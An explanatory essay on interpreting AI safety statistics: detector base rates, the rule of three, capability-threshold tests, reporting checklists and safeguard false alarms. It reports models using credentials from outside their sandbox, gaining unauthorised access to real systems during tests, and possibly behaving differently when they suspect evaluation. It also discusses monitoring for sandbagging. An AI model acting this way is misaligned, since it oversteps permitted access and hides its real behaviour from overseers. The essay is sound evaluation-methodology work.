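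The estimates could be very sensitive to the detector's false-positive rate. If a detector with 80% recall flags 0.15% of users, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would mean that about 0.125% of users really have such conversations, while a rate of 0.10% would mean that only about 0.063% do. An error in the false-positive rate of one user in 2,000 would therefore double or halve the result. OpenAI published neither the recall nor the precision of its detection, and did not say whether it had corrected its estimates for them. It described the estimates as its best at the time and said they might change materially.

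### How the choice of scenarios sets the rate

The same announcement also gave figures on how often ChatGPT responds badly. An automated evaluation rated the updated model's answers compliant with OpenAI's rules in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version.

OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the failure rate of nearly three-quarters does not show how often ChatGPT had been failing users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Choosing cases partly because the old model failed them also makes an update look better. Non-compliant answers fell by about 90% in the test but by an estimated 65% in real conversations about difficult mental-health issues.

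Test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, need the same care. Anthropic's testers put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment). Pogorelec reported that the model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026) put the improvement in the headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

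The 3.1% does not mean that the model breaks out of its environment in 3 of every 100 tasks for customers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of scenarios that tempt it strongly and in 0.1% of ordinary ones. The overall rate then depends on the mix:

| Share of tempting scenarios | Overall rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% |

The model is the same in every row. A developer could lower its published rate from one year to the next just by adding more ordinary scenarios.

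Rates from the same set of scenarios are more useful for comparing models. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be due to chance in any test of reasonable size. But testers would need about 60,000 independent scenarios for each model to tell 3.1% from 3.3% with confidence.

A low rate per completion can also mean a much higher rate per task. Anthropic reported that, in its internal monitoring of an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, one group of unwanted actions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of including such an action, about 1% of tasks with 100 completions would include at least one.

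### What a test without failures can rule out

Sometimes testers see no failures at all. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

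When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is called the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. In an older example, Meehl's clinic had no suicides among about 5,000 patients, which puts the upper limit at 3 / 5,000, or 0.06%.

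| Clean tests | Highest plausible rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The upper limit on the failure rate is too low if the tests are not independent. A developer who writes 20 scenarios and runs each one 50 times has 1,000 results. If the model nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, those results are worth little more than 20 tests, and about 14% of similar scenarios could still lead to failure.

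The estimate of the highest plausible failure rate is also too low if testers can overlook failures. If their monitor detects only half of them, the correct estimate is twice as high. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and no overtly malicious actions. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the monitoring would have detected such behavior.

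Running millions of tests is expensive, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict failures that a small test would miss. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. This probability is almost zero for most questions but much higher for a few. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably as the number of questions increases. From a small sample, they could forecast how likely the riskiest questions in a set up to 1,000 times as large were to produce behaviours such as giving dangerous chemical instructions.

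The method gets more information from each test because a question with a 1% chance of a bad answer counts as a warning even if the testers got a harmless answer. But like the rule of three, it assumes that real users ask the same sort of questions as the testers.

### Models that suspect a test

More testing does not help if models behave differently when tested. Anthropic checks for this by having an investigator examine a model's internal activity during test conversations. An AI judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tested model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice.

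In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 for suspicion of being evaluated in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the suspicion's effect on the model's behaviour.

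If models behave better when they suspect a test, the measured rate is too low. Suppose a model never breaks the rules in scenarios it takes for tests, and testers measure an overall rate of 3.1%:

| Share of scenarios the model takes for tests | Rate in the other scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 31% |

The last column gives the rate to expect in real use, where the model would see no sign of a test. The 43% and the 3.1% come from different sets of tests, so the 5.4% is only an illustration.

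A test could also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks nothing is real may take risks that it would avoid elsewhere. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

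Until the size and direction of the effect are known, the rule of three gives a limit only for behaviour in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness of tests is more common than the company believes.

### Tests for a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would test their models for such abilities. These tests are now also part of the companies' own safety policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

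Precision and recall are of no use for judging dangerous-capability tests, because calculating them would require many models, some known to have the dangerous ability and others known to lack it. Only a few leading models come out each year, and researchers have no collection of models confirmed to help build bioweapons on which to check their tests. The main question is whether a test measures the danger at all.

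Most tests measure something related to the dangerous capability that is easier and safer to study. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of specialists use the model on demanding scientific projects, some involving viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the virus project, 13 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

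An official could quote the 15 days as evidence of danger or the 3 out of 10 as evidence of safety. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that outsiders could not tell what result would have led to the opposite decision.

Dangerous-capability tests are best at ruling out a danger. If a model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, and the testers have made a serious effort to get its best performance, it probably lacks the ability. Once a model passes, the test can no longer rule out the danger, because the tasks are too easy to show how much further the model's abilities go.

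In June 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, intended as a quick way to find an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not carry out research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably by itself, based partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

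### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The company revised the threshold's definition in August 2026 and announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met it. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had not observed the required speed-up in current models.

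Five days earlier, METR had published an assessment based on internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of this acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate as about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3.

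He also objected that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document released with the model on 9 November, had not treated the threshold as met. The card and the filing may differ because a system card covers one model, while the filing concerned the company's overall progress. Policymakers who read only the card would have reached a different conclusion about the threshold from those who read only the filing.

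This alarm was a forecast that nobody can yet confirm or refute. Anthropic may still have been right to raise it, because safeguards take time to build, and a company that waited for a confirmed result might have to use a dangerous model without them. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and much of the evidence for this one was secret.

The amount of access also affected what METR could conclude. In September it had tested Mythos 5.2 with ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR refers readers to its later assessment for a broader view because it had much more internal information for that assessment. METR discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the September summary before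 METR approved the final text.

### STREAM and three model reports

Developers usually publish the results of capability tests in a model report, also called a system card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, then proposed a checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Like TRIPOD in medicine, the checklist sets out what to report but does not assess whether the test was good.

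STREAM asks developers to explain:

- what danger the test relates to, and what score would rule it in or out
- how many questions it has and how testers marked the answers
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get its best performance
- how uncertain the score is
- how human experts did on the same test
- what evidence would have changed the conclusion

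The first and last items require a developer to state what its figures mean for a decision. TRIPOD+AI has no requirement this direct. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, STREAM lets the developer show it to an independent body, which then publicly confirms having seen it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one test. But the best-documented test in the Gemini report met only 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. None of the reports included a sample question, fully described how testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or specified which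 results would have disproved its conclusions.

Missing details could change how a reader understood the scores:

- The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat them on three of six tests and was roughly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)
- In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question, which suggested no progress. On a harder version, where the model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.
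- Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing an example, so readers could not tell whether it required planning or only the recall of facts. A test that short is also imprecise. A model that got 20 of the 33 right could have a true score anywhere from about 44% to 75%.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them. They chose three reports that were more detailed than most. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the checklist existed, so the results show what the checklist would add but not whether developers follow it.

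### GovAI's recommendations on safeguards

Once a model might be dangerous, its safety depends on the safeguards around it, and the base rate becomes important again. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It makes seven recommendations, including that developers should:

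- test safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the false-positive rate on harmless prompts
- report results separately for each form in which they offer a model
- explain how safeguards will become stricter as models become more capable
- give vetted scientists access with fewer restrictions, under additional oversight

If developers also reported the recall, readers could calculate the precision. As with the detectors for hijacked agents, however, the result would depend on which harmless prompts the developers used, because a virologist's question is much more likely to set off a biology safeguard than a request for a recipe.

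Anthropic's newest models illustrate the second recommendation. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. A single figure for the underlying model would therefore not describe either version.

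### When most alarms can be wrong

If a miss could be catastrophic, a detector may be worth using even when almost all its alarms are false. By the same reasoning as for net benefit, someone who considers a missed attack a million times as bad as a needless block should act on any alarm with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Anthropic followed a milder form of this argument with Fable 5, accepting more blocked requests so that it could release the model sooner.

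A false alarm also does less harm if a second check follows it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company, after finding the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

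Only about one in 2.3 million flags from the first scan led to a serious incident, but the scan was useful because it removed 98% of the transcripts. The remaining 9.2 million were still too many for people to review. At a minute each, they would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work. The scan caught all four known incidents, but its recall is less certain than that suggests. A scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four about one time in 20.

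The most obvious limit of this argument is the time needed to check alarms. Applied to a million sessions a day, Abbasi and colleagues' statistical model would raise about 200,000 alarms. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 17,000 hours of work every day. Analysts would have to ignore most of the alarms or rush through them, and could miss the real attacks among them.

False alarms also affect biologists and security researchers more than most users, because they ask the questions most likely to trigger a safeguard. Some of them work on vaccines or repair the weaknesses that attackers exploit, so blocking them can make a catastrophe more likely. The simple comparison leaves out this risk.

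If the assumed loss is large enough, the same argument would justify blocking every request, not just those a detector flags. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous and a miss were a million times as bad as a needless block, blocking every request would be better than allowing them all. Someone who accepts those numbers should ask whether to offer the model at all, or explain why the detector catches enough dangerous requests to make allowing the rest safe. A high potential loss can justify low precision, but it does not make up for unknown recall.

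### A detector headline, rewritten

A press officer might report the AUROC of 0.879 as "New tool spots hijacked AI agents with 88% accuracy". At a 2% base rate, the tool's accuracy would be about 81%, and neither figure would help a security team decide whether to use it. The version below gives the counts as natural frequencies, with a range that covers both sampling error and the effect of easier or harder harmless sessions.

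Researchers tested a new tool for detecting hijacked AI agents on 1,656 computer-generated sessions, using a threshold meant to catch 80% of hijacks. It caught about three in four. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions were hijacked, the tool would flag about 203 sessions, catching 15 hijacks and missing five. About 8% of its alarms would be right, with a plausible range of 3% to 15%. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, about 0.4% would be right. Nobody knows the true share of hijacked sessions. On records from a different source, the tool did no better than guessing.
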